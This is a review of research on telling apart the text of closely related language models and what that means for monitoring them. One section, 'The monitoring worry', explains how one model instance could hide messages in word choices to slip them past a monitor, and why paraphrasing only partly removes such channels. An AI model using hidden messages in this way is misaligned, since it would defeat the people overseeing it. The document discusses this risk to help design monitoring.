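# How well the outputs of closely related language models can be told apart, and what this means for monitoring

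## What it means to tell two models apart

Model attribution is the task of deciding which language model produced a given text. Most of its methods come from stylometry, which identifies authors from measurable writing habits, such as how often they use particular words. Researchers usually train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled samples to sort new texts by source. These classifiers do well when the candidate models come from different companies, but much worse when they are closely related, such as two versions of one product, or a model and a copy that someone has trained a little further.

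Companies run many copies of one model side by side, often with one copy reading what another has written. They may supervise these copies with a monitor, a person or program that reads the outputs to find unwanted behaviour. Whether the monitor can tell which model wrote a text depends on how recognisable each model's writing is, though it may not need to know this to do its job.

### Why a text carries traces of its source

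A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the software should always take the most likely token. Above zero, the random draw makes the output vary from run to run.

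The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on what came before:

P(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

A model, together with its prompt and settings, defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could write, and any one text is a single draw from it. Habits of wording are features of that distribution. One model may begin sentences with "However" slightly more often than another, or tend to use "which" where the other uses "that". A single sentence isn't enough to identify the source, but a page contains hundreds of word choices, and the small differences add up across them.

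*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) used the word "fingerprint" for slight differences in how often models use certain words and grammatical forms. This report uses it more broadly, for any unplanned statistical regularity in a model's output that helps to identify the model. This excludes watermarks, which developers insert on purpose. The paper also found that fingerprints often persist across a family, meaning the models that one developer releases under a shared name, such as Llama, Qwen or Claude. Plots of how often models used each part of speech looked much the same for small and large LLaMA models, but differed markedly among the models of another group, BigScience.

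Models in the same family share a brand, but lineage depends on whether one model descends from another. This can happen through further training, fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on selected examples) or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A model can descend from another company's model and may inherit its style. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used several leading models as detectors to identify the source of unlabelled texts. The three strongest attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. The misattributions don't prove the accusation, since a detector may simply name a familiar model when given text from a new one. But the detectors also cited some of the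 same traits, such as a dry wit, in texts by Kimi K3 and Claude, and cited them far less often in texts by earlier Kimi models.

### Four questions and two kinds of test

When a machine may have written a text, asking who wrote it can mean at least four things: whether the author was a person or a machine, which developer's model it was, which exact model it was, and which instance (running copy) of that model it was. People often confuse these questions and then mistake a good result on one for a good result on the next.

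Detection becomes less accurate as the question becomes more specific. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of wholly machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. To test whether detectors could also identify the developer and the model, they collected stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Fable 5.2, the best detector in that test, identified the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and for 59.9% of all the texts. It identified the right product line (such as Claude Opus) for 41.0% and the exact model for 10.7%. Among 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, it identified the exact model once.

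That last figure comes from open-ended naming, in which Desai and colleagues showed the detector one text and no list of candidates. A detector can fail at this because the texts are alike or because it has never encountered the model and so can't name it. The figure therefore doesn't prove that new models from one developer write alike. A model's age seems to matter a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts from the three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026.

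Most experiments use a closed candidate list instead. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (2024) describes the usual task as a choice among k known generators. The classifier trains on samples from all of them, so it doesn't need to know their names beforehand, and the accuracy of random guessing provides a clear chance level. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used both eight-way tests, where chance is 12.5%, and two-way tests, where it is 50%. An accuracy of 60% is nearly five times chance in the first case but only modestly above it in the second. Open-ended naming has no such fixed baseline, because a detector that always answered "OpenAI" would be right as often as OpenAI's texts appeared in the sample.

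A classifier that chooses from a closed list has to pick one of the candidates even when none of them wrote the text. A high score therefore shows that the listed sources differ, but gives little evidence of how the classifier would handle text from an unlisted one.

### How well any reader could do

For two candidates there is an exact ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that source A produces each text x with probability P(x), that source B produces it with probability Q(x), and that the two are equally likely in advance. The best possible reader knows both distributions perfectly and names whichever source gives the text the higher probability. That reader's accuracy is

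best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

TV is the total variation distance, and the sum runs over all possible texts. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. The result is standard in statistics. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) presents it for human and machine writing, but the derivation doesn't require either source to be human.

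A toy case shows the arithmetic. Two models answer a request, and the reader sees only the first word of the reply.

| First word | Model A | Model B | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Sure | 0.3 | 0.3 | either |
| Yes | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |

The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the total variation distance is 0.2 and the best accuracy is 60%. No classifier can do better from this one word, because it contains no more information about which model wrote it. If the reader sees the first words of two independent replies from the same model, the best accuracy rises to 64%. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a 2023 paper, shows that it approaches 100% as independent samples accumulate, provided the distributions differ at all.

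The formula is most useful for finding a lower bound on the distance from a classifier's accuracy, since nobody can write down the full distribution of a real model's texts and compute the distance directly. If a classifier reaches 75% accuracy on fresh texts from two equally common sources, the distance between them must be at least 0.5, give or take sampling error. Low accuracy doesn't show that the distance is small. If a classifier reaches only 52%, the two distributions may be nearly identical, or it may just be a poor classifier.

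The assumption of equal odds will also often fail in real monitoring. Schnell describes a detector that correctly classifies 95% of machine-written essays and 95% of human ones. If only one essay in a hundred is machine-written, about 16% of the essays it flags are machine-written. The same arithmetic would apply to a monitor looking for the output of one rare model among many common ones.

### Two instances of the same model

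Two instances with identical weights (the numbers fixed by training) perform the same calculation when they have the same prompt, settings and tools. P(x) therefore equals Q(x) for every text x, so the total variation distance is zero, and no reader who sees only the text can tell the instances apart with better than 50% accuracy, even if that reader is a third copy of the same model.

The two instances will usually write different texts because each makes its own random draws, but the difference doesn't show which instance wrote which text. Similarly, if two dice from the same mould show a four and a two, nothing about the four shows which die it came from. A thousand texts from one instance carry no more information about which instance wrote them than a single text does.

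Asking questions can't tell identical instances apart either. Schnell points out that an interrogator who chooses each question based on earlier answers can sometimes distinguish sources that a passive reader can't. But when the instances are identical, any given exchange is as likely with one as with the other, however many questions are asked.

Two instances of the same model can be told apart only by something outside the weights. Suppose one copy has a company's tax records in its context (the text it is given to work from) and another has the company's source code. Their reports will differ, and a reader may sort them perfectly, but the reader is detecting the difference in context. If the contexts were swapped, the reader would swap the labels too. The same is true of differences in instructions or available tools. A company that wants to know which copy wrote a message should check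 its logs, which record the source of each message.

Equal weights and equal prompts don't quite guarantee equal probabilities, because servers process many users' requests together in batches. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a change in the batch can change how the server carries out its arithmetic and so shift the scores slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker could use such shifts to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load. Two copies on different machines might therefore differ very slightly in principle, but anyone who exploited the difference would be identifying the conditions on a server rather than a personal style in one copy.

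### From human authors to neural ones

Attempts to measure style go back to the nineteenth century, when T. C. Mendenhall counted the lengths of words and sentences in literary works. The most influential study is *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963), which examined twelve of the *Federalist* papers, essays of 1787–88 supporting the US Constitution, that Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both had a claim to. Crude measures such as sentence length did not help, because the two men's sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. Topical words such as "war" were unreliable because their frequency depends on the subject. Small filler words such as "upon" worked better. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in a thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand. At those rates, a 2,000-word essay by Hamilton should contain about six uses. If the counts follow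 a Poisson distribution, which fitted this word rather well, an essay of that length by Madison is nearly 300 times as likely to contain none as one by Hamilton. Mosteller and Wallace combined many such words and attributed all twelve papers to Madison. *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods* (Stamatatos, 2008) explains that filler words work because writers use them largely unconsciously and whatever the topic.

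Researchers applied the method to neural networks once these could write passable prose. Uchendu, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, fed 1,066 news headlines to eight generators and compared the results with the journalists' own articles. Their best method, which used simple linguistic features, scored an average F1 of 0.90 at telling apart the nine sources, eight generators and the human writers (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1). Some generators were easy to identify; one averaged about 110 words per sentence. In the same year Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, tried the harder task of separating variants of a single model, the news generator Grover. Their classifiers picked the right one of three sizes only 42–44% of the time, against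 a chance level of 33.3%. When they added human articles as a fourth class, the classifier they inspected separated those with over 90% accuracy. Sampling settings were easier to identify than size. About 70% of the time, classifiers identified which of three fairly widely spaced cut-offs for unlikely tokens had been used. Methods that ignored word order did about as well as those that used it, so the differences were mostly in word choice.

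### The monitoring worry

A model can also hide a message in its word choice. Suppose a company has one instance of a model write reports and another act on them, while a monitor reads everything that passes between the two. The first instance could write "large" to send one signal and "big" to send another. Twenty such choices, each between two equally natural words, could encode any of about a million messages without making the report read oddly. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography. Two instances of one model are a natural concern because they share any associations between wording and meaning that the model learned in training.

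In the proposed paraphrase defence, a separate model rewords each text before it reaches the reader, so that "large" may become "big" or "sizeable". This should keep the facts while removing any code hidden in the choice of words. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) credits Roger and Greenblatt with proposing paraphrasing against hidden reasoning in 2023, and distinguishes two ways it could help: the receiving model may get less out of the text, or the monitor may get more. The strength of the defence needs measuring, but it is clearly limited because a sender can also encode a message in which facts it mentions, or in their order, and a paraphraser that keeps the content may keep that message too.

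## Five companies' models and four sizes of one model

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare models from different companies, which are easy to tell apart, and models from the same family, which are harder. They collected 11,000 texts from each model, 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. All the models in a comparison answered the same prompts, so the classifier could not identify a text's source from its subject.

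They built the classifier from a text-embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning. They added a layer that gives each candidate a score, then fine-tuned the combined model on the labelled texts. The classifier processed at most the first 512 tokens of a text, or a few hundred words.

Five of the models were chat models from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, xAI's Grok-2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Four more were small instruction-tuned models, which are trained to answer requests: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. (The "B" stands for billions of parameters.) Sun and colleagues also tested the base versions of these four. A base model has learned to continue text from a huge corpus but hasn't had the later training, called post-training, that turns it into an assistant.

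### Different companies

The classifier picked the right one of the five chat models for 97.1% of the test texts, where chance is 20%. With two candidates, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% for GPT-4o versus DeepSeek-V3 to 99.9% for Gemini versus DeepSeek-V3. The four small instruction-tuned models were about as easy to tell apart, with 96.3% accuracy where chance is 25%. With ten candidates, Sun and colleagues reached 92.2% accuracy.

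People find this much harder. The researchers' own accuracy was only 60% to 70% when they tried to tell two models apart, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on answers to one collection of prompts and tested it on answers to another. Across four collections, its accuracy on the small instruction-tuned models stayed between 88.3% and 99.1%, so it had learned more than how the models respond to one set of prompts. Asking the models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%.

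All of these models are now old. Sun and colleagues collected the chat texts between November 2024 and February 2025, and Anthropic's *Release Notes* list the version of Claude they used as retired on October 22, 2025. Desai and colleagues' 2026 tests showed that large differences between companies have outlasted those models, but a trained classifier goes out of date. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), Ko, Lee and colleagues trained Sun and colleagues' method on one version of each of five model families. Its accuracy fell from 99.56% on those versions to 71.98% on newer ones.

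### Four sizes of Qwen2.5

For the within-family test, Sun and colleagues used four instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The classifier identified the right size 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The 59.8% accuracy for the four sizes of Qwen2.5 is more fairly compared with the 96.3% for the small instruction-tuned models than with the 97.1% for the chat models. The tests on the Qwen2.5 sizes and the small models both had four candidates, including Qwen2.5 7B, and used the same source of prompts and greedy decoding (a temperature of zero). The chat model test had a different number of candidates and used the models' default sampling settings. Accuracy was 36.5 percentage points lower when the other three candidates were other sizes of Qwen2.5 instead of models from other companies.

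The accuracies for pairs of sizes varied a good deal (chance is 50%):

| | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7B** | 77.0% | 81.2% | 83.4% |
| **14B** | | 63.1% | 85.5% |
| **32B** | | | 84.8% |

Size differences alone don't explain this pattern. The 32B model is about 2.3 times as large as the 14B model, and the 72B model is about 2.3 times as large as the 32B model, yet the first pair gave 63.1% and the second 84.8%. Alibaba may have trained the 72B model somewhat differently, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

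By the formula in the previous section, 63.1% means that the total variation distance between the 14B and 32B models' texts is at least 0.26, and 85.5% means that the distance between the 14B and 72B models' texts is at least 0.71. A better classifier might raise both bounds. Sun and colleagues' comparison of embedding models gives some reason to expect this. On the four base models from different companies, a classifier built on BERT, a network from 2018, scored 66.0%, while one built on the newer network they used everywhere else scored 87.3%. On the five chat models, the same change raised accuracy only from 91.1% to 97.1%. The choice of classifier seems to matter most when the differences are subtle, so the 59.8% may reflect the limits of the method as well as the similarity of the models.

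A later paper, *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), reports a similar gap with a simpler classifier. A logistic regression on text embeddings identified a text's model family 80.4% of the time and the individual model 49.6% of the time. Part of this gap arises because there are more models than families, so a random guess is less likely to identify the right model.

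### One model under different settings

Sun and colleagues generated texts from Llama 3.1 8B with four sampling methods and trained classifiers to tell which method had produced each text. This task is close to separating two instances of one model, which they didn't try. The methods were greedy decoding, sampling from the model's full distribution, top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

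The highest accuracy for any pair was 59.6%, for greedy decoding against sampling from the full distribution. The three pairs that didn't involve greedy decoding gave 50.0%, 51.0% and 52.1%, at or barely above chance. When Sun and colleagues asked a classifier to choose among five temperatures from 0 to 1, it was right 37.9% of the time. They call this only marginally better than chance, though it is nearly double the 20% expected from guessing.

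Changing the sampling settings changes the distribution of texts, but the classifier still detected little difference. Two instances with the same prompt and settings don't have even that difference in distribution.

Tay and colleagues had found almost the reverse with Grover, whose settings were easier to identify than its size. One likely reason is that their cut-offs were widely spaced. Another is that an instruction-tuned model often puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so cutting off unlikely tokens has little effect.

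### Which features carry the signal

To find out what information the classifiers were using, Sun and colleagues removed one kind at a time from the texts and trained a new classifier on what remained.

| What the classifier saw | Chat models (chance 20%) | Instruction-tuned (chance 25%) | Base (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, no punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
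| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only, every word masked | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar, argument and the order of ideas but leaves the count of each word unchanged. Those counts were enough to classify the chat models' outputs with 88.9% accuracy. Shuffling the letters destroys the words as well, and this removed most of the signal.

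Some of the words that distinguish the models are common function words, which Mosteller and Wallace also relied on for the *Federalist* papers. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models did. GPT-4o favoured "such as", "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". A simple classifier using only the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5% accuracy on the chat models.

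The opening of a reply is especially informative. A classifier that saw only the first token was right about half the time on both the chat models and the instruction-tuned ones. The first word often reflects habit, such as whether an assistant starts with "Certainly" or goes straight to the answer. Accuracy rose as the classifier saw more of the reply and began to level off at around 256 tokens.

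Formatting is the other strong cue. The classifier still identified 73.1% of the chat texts when every word was replaced by a placeholder, leaving only the bold type, headers, lists and code blocks. For instance, GPT-4o tended to put the key point of each list item in bold, while Claude mostly used plain lists. Formatting did little to distinguish the base models, which tend to write plain text.

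Sun and colleagues ran these tests only on models from different companies. The four sizes of Qwen2.5 may differ in vocabulary, formatting or answer quality, and the published results don't show which of these differences the 59.8% depends on.

### Rewritten texts

A paraphraser would change word counts and formatting, so the next experiment used another model, GPT-4o mini, to produce three versions of every text: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and a one-paragraph summary. On the five chat models, accuracy was 91.4% for paraphrases, 91.8% for translations and 58.1% for summaries, compared with 97.8% for the originals in this test.

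Sun and colleagues got these figures by training each classifier on thousands of paraphrases labelled with the model that wrote the original, so it could learn whatever differences survived the rewriting. The results show that a paraphrase still contains information about its source. They don't show that a classifier trained on ordinary texts would recognise a paraphrased one, and classifiers tested that way have done worse.

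The result held when Sun and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B as the rewriter. They got 92.6% for paraphrases, 94.3% for translations and 71.5% for summaries. The GPT-4o mini figures in that comparison were 93.6%, 93.9% and 63.7%. These are a little higher than the GPT-4o mini figures in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The differences that survive translation into Chinese must be something like which points an answer covers, in what order and in how much detail, since a preference for "such as" over "for example" would be lost. When Sun and colleagues had a language model describe the differences, it characterised GPT-4o's answers as detailed and explanatory, with plenty of background, and Claude's as short and focused on the essentials. Summarising removes much of that detail, which would explain why it reduced accuracy most. Even so, accuracy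 after summarising was 58.1%, nearly three times the chance level.

Sun and colleagues infer that meaning matters more than exact word choice for identifying a model, but the evidence doesn't quite support ranking one above the other. Accuracy was 88.9% when the words were shuffled, which removes the order of ideas, and 91.4% when the text was paraphrased, which presumably removes much of the wording. Either kind of information is nearly enough on its own, so a reader who loses one can still use the other.

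### Where the differences come from

Sun and colleagues' classifier also separated Qwen2.5 7B from its own base version with 96.8% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the 7B and 72B instruction-tuned models. By this measure, post-training changed the 7B model's writing more than a tenfold difference in size did.

Sun and colleagues had their base models continue passages of web text at a temperature of 0.6, and had their instruction-tuned models answer chat prompts with greedy decoding. If they reused those texts for this comparison, the classifier could have scored well by telling web text from chat replies.

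Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, made a cleaner comparison. They gave base and post-trained versions of several models the same human-written openings to continue, and kept only continuations within 20% of the original's length. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. On an equal mixture of the two, guessing "post-trained" for every flagged text and "base" otherwise would be right about 95% of the time, although Pangram wasn't designed for that task. So the 96.8% is plausible even without mismatched prompts.

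By contrast, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no statistically significant change in its measure of stylistic divergence. But the changes ranged from a 14% fall to a thirteenfold rise, and a test that can't distinguish a rise that large from noise isn't strong evidence that divergence stayed the same. A model's style can also change without changing the measured divergence.

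Post-training needn't push every model the same way, either. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in ten essays by each version of Llama 3.1 8B and found 0.49 per thousand words from the base version and none from the instruction-tuned one. It attributes a rise to 14.03 per thousand words to OpenAI's post-training. The Llama figure rests on about four dashes, so it is only suggestive. If companies push their models in different directions, post-training would make those models easier to tell apart, and Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their classifier separated the base versions of Llama and Qwen with 81.7% accuracy and the instruction-tuned versions with 97.8%, although the two tests again used different prompts and settings.

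The best evidence that training examples shape a model's style comes from two experiments in which Sun and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves. First they took two base models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and fine-tuned both on the same set of dialogues, which ChatGPT had generated. A classifier's accuracy at telling the pair apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. (They don't explain which versions the 96.5% describes. Elsewhere they report 98.3% for the two base models and 99.9% for the companies' own instruction-tuned versions, so the drop is large on any reading.)

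Training on the same examples had made two models with different origins hard to tell apart. For the reverse test, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on answers written by Llama and the other on Gemma's answers to the same prompts. A classifier separated the two copies with 98.9% accuracy.

Shared lineage therefore poorly predicts how alike two models will sound, at least when one has been substantially fine-tuned on someone else's writing. The experiments also show that a model can pick up another's style by training on its outputs, which is what Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot would require.

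Sun and colleagues tried to use such resemblances to find which models are most alike. They left one model out of the classifier's training data, then recorded how it classified that model's texts. It attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's texts to GPT-4o. It attributed 55.9% of GPT-4o's texts and 76.0% of DeepSeek-V3's to Phi-4, a Microsoft model whose training relied heavily on synthetic data (text generated by other models). Because the classifier had to choose among five models, these figures identify only the nearest match among them. They can't establish that one model learned from another, because two models trained on similar material would look alike in the same way.

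## Models that differ only in random seed or data order

After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same dialogues, a classifier could still tell their outputs apart a little better than chance. The difference could have many causes, because the two models have different designs and were pretrained on different text. To separate the causes, researchers have to train models from scratch and change one thing at a time.

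Training data is an obvious and strong cause of differences between models' outputs. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier trained to distinguish passages from three large web collections. The classifier could often identify which collection a model had been trained on from text the model generated, although the classifier itself had been trained only on the original passages. It is less obvious whether models trained on identical data would still produce distinguishable text.

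### What a random seed changes

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. The training software then feeds the data through the network in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the weights slightly so that the network gives that text a higher probability. Developers usually shuffle the data first, so the order of the batches is random too.

Computers produce this randomness with a formula that starts from a chosen number, called the random seed. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 gives the network different initial weights and a different data order, but doesn't change its design, its settings or the data. Each adjustment depends on the current weights, so the two training runs diverge and produce two distinct models with different weights.

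### Changing one thing at a time

In 2025 a research team measured how much each of these factors matters. The team trained small models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and compared them three at a time, so chance accuracy was always 33.3%. Two classifiers tried to identify which of the three had written a text. One used only the count of each token (called word counts here, for simplicity). The other was a neural network that reads the tokens in order, so it can also pick up grammar and phrasing. Both learned from labelled samples and then needed only the generated text.

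| What differed between the three models | Word counts | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Random seed (initial weights and data order) | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Initial weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

When the models differed only in data order, the word-count classifier told them apart about as well as when the whole seed differed, and the neural classifier came within two percentage points of its whole-seed result. Data order therefore accounts for most of the seed's effect.

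All these accuracies are lower than the team's accuracies for public models from different developers. Some of those models had obvious giveaways, such as the fragments of Chinese characters that helped to identify Qwen2. Strings such as "XXXX", which often stand in for a phone number or email address, helped to identify the Japanese model Sarashina2. These patterns come from how developers chose and cleaned the training data, so they can't distinguish models trained on the same data.

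The classifier's 55.6% accuracy on three model sizes is higher than Tay and colleagues' result for three sizes of Grover, but it is still wrong on almost half the texts. A larger model can learn the data more closely than a small one, so the classifier may be detecting quality as much as style. The learning-rate result has the same problem, because the model with the lowest rate scored 46.4% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, while the other two scored 52.2% and 53.8%.

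Differences in ability affect the comparison of seeds less. The three models trained with different seeds scored 52.2%, 51.4% and 52.0% on HellaSwag, and were similarly close on most of the other tests. The classifier could hardly have told them apart by how well they wrote, yet it still beat chance by almost 13 percentage points.

### Why counting words is nearly enough

Reading the tokens in order, rather than just counting them, raised accuracy by only 1.6 points for models with different seeds, compared with more than 16 points for models of different sizes. The neural classifier apparently gained little accuracy from sentence structure, the order of ideas or the way a passage develops. The three models with different seeds seem to differ mainly in how often they use particular words.

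The table also suggests that those word preferences come partly from the order of the training data. The models in the learning-rate and weight-decay tests all had the same seed, so they saw the data in the same order, as did the models that differed only in initial weights. The word-count classifier scored between 37.9% and 39.4% in these three tests, and reached about 44.5% only when the data order changed. This would make sense if the most recent batches have an outsized influence on a model's vocabulary. A model that saw many pages about gardening near the end of training might use gardening words slightly more often than one that saw the same pages near the beginning.

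The team considers differences in word frequency unlikely to cause significant practical problems. That seems right for ordinary uses of a model, since nobody is harmed if one copy writes "large" slightly more often than another. These differences matter more for hidden messages, though a stable preference for one word is not itself a message.

Finding these small differences also takes a lot of data. The team trained its classifiers on up to a million texts per model, a hundred times as many as Sun and colleagues used. Even with that much data, the neural classifier misidentified the seed for more than half the texts. A company could generate that many texts from its own models, but an outsider with a few thousand collected posts could not expect the same accuracy.

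### Whether the differences fade

The same team trained further models on 1 trillion tokens, ten times as many as before, and tested them at six points during training. The neural classifier's accuracy fell as training went on, both for models that differed only in data order and for those that differed only in initial weights. All the models were learning to imitate the same body of text, so one would expect chance differences from early training to matter less as they got better at it.

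The team nevertheless argues that fingerprints won't vanish in practice, because developers can rarely hold everything except the seed fixed and also train for long enough. This argument is persuasive for commercial models, which usually differ in much more than a seed. It gives less reason to think that two large models differing only in seed would stay distinguishable, because the trend in the experiment was toward models becoming harder to tell apart.

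Fine-tuning offers better support for the team's view. The team made three copies of a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on one pass through Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, changing only the order of the examples. The neural classifier identified the right copy 40.3% of the time and the word-count classifier 39.9%. So a short run was enough to make identical models slightly different, even without the differences in training content that usually separate fine-tuned versions. When the team instead fine-tuned three separately pretrained models on the examples in one fixed order, the neural classifier scored only slightly higher, at 40.8%. Each later round of training can therefore add new differences, even though pretraining may wear away the effects of a seed.

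### When the reader has the candidate models

Someone who has the candidate models can calculate the probability that each one assigns to a text, without training a classifier. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to find traces of data order. A palimpsest is a parchment that has been erased and written over, with the old writing still faintly visible. Similarly, a language model retains recent training text best, while older text fades without quite disappearing.

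For their closest comparison, Kuditipudi and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had published several versions of its final training phase. At both 1 and 7 billion parameters, three versions were trained on the same last 50 billion tokens in different random orders. That phase was about 1% of pretraining. The researchers generated text from one version and checked whether that version assigned it an unusually high probability compared with the other two.

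With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014 for the larger model and 0.006 for the smaller one. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the text had no connection with the candidate model.) But in a quarter of the trials, the p-value was above 0.06 for the larger model and above 0.14 for the smaller. These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the calculation estimates the normal spread of scores from just two comparison models and treats that estimate as reliable. Still, in at least three-quarters of the trials at each size, the text was more probable under its true source than under the average of the other two models.

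The 640 tokens were pooled from many passages of at most 32 tokens each, so this was not a test on one short reply. Still, the test used far less text than the million samples used to train a classifier, and it worked on models that had already been trained on trillions of tokens. This suggests that the low accuracies in the table are partly due to the classifiers' limits.

A monitor inside the company that built the models could run such a test, but an outsider with only the text could not. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer a much weaker alternative that requires no copies of the model but does require the training data in its original order. It searches the text for runs of eight tokens that also occur in the training data, then checks whether the matches come more often from later batches. On text from Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, the median p-value was 0.30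 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million, which is roughly ten novels' worth of text.

Traces of data order last longest in the model's probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured the probabilities that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model assigned to passages from its first pass through the training data, after it had trained on another 544 billion tokens. The probabilities still correlated with the original order of the passages, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, but the test took 64 million tokens of queries. The correlations in these tests are tiny and can be detected only with a large amount of data.

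### Traces of the initial weights

A model's initial weights leave a trace in its outputs that can be detected even before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random strings of tokens to untrained networks and recorded which token each network ranked first as the next one. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an unbiased network would rank any given token first about 0.002% of the time. An untrained GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters ranked one particular token first for 6.35% of the longest inputs. With a different seed, the same network ranked a different token first 10.2% of the time. The effect was much weaker in a small Llama 2-style network, where no token ranked first more than 0.09% of the time.

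Li and colleagues trace the preference to two kinds of layer in the network. Layers of the first kind apply a function that treats positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the internal representations of unrelated inputs towards a common direction. Attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, average those representations and strengthen whatever they share. In a simplified version, the similarity between the representations of unrelated inputs was 0.31 after one layer of the first kind. Adding a second raised it to 0.49, while adding an attention layer instead raised it to 0.98. The random initial weights determine the common direction, and therefore which tokens the network favours.

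Training hides most but not all of this preference. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their untrained starting points and found a correlation of only about 0.006, which was still above the random baseline. They used this to build a test of whether two models share a lineage. The test gives both models the same random inputs and selects the output positions where both have unusually low average values. It then checks whether the two models' values at those positions rise and fall together across the inputs more than two sets of random numbers would. A p-value below 0.01 counts as evidence of shared lineage.

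Li and colleagues trained four models on the same data in the same order from different initial weights, then applied a version of the test that selects unusually high values. Each model matched its own starting point, with p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.003. None of the four mismatched pairs passed the threshold, though one came fairly close, at 0.035 on one of the two statistical tests. Four seeds are a small sample, and failing to find a correlation is weaker evidence than finding one. But training data is an unlikely explanation for the result, since the data and its order were identical.

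The trace also persisted when Li and colleagues trained one of these models further on computer code, a large change in subject. The test still linked the model to its parent, while four older methods did not. In the 2026 version of their paper, Tong and colleagues warn that most earlier evaluations tested models after fine-tuning, when lineage is considerably easier to detect, and may have given a false sense of safety.

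Both seed tests require running the two models on specially made inputs and recording either the scores for every token or the hidden states, the numbers inside the network from which it computes those scores. The tests could help a developer prove that someone had copied its model, but they don't use generated text, so they are no use to a monitor that sees only a report or a message. The nearest evidence for such a monitor is the 39.9% accuracy in telling apart models that differed only in initial weights, which is 6.6 percentage points above guessing.

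## Closely related models as identifying cues are removed

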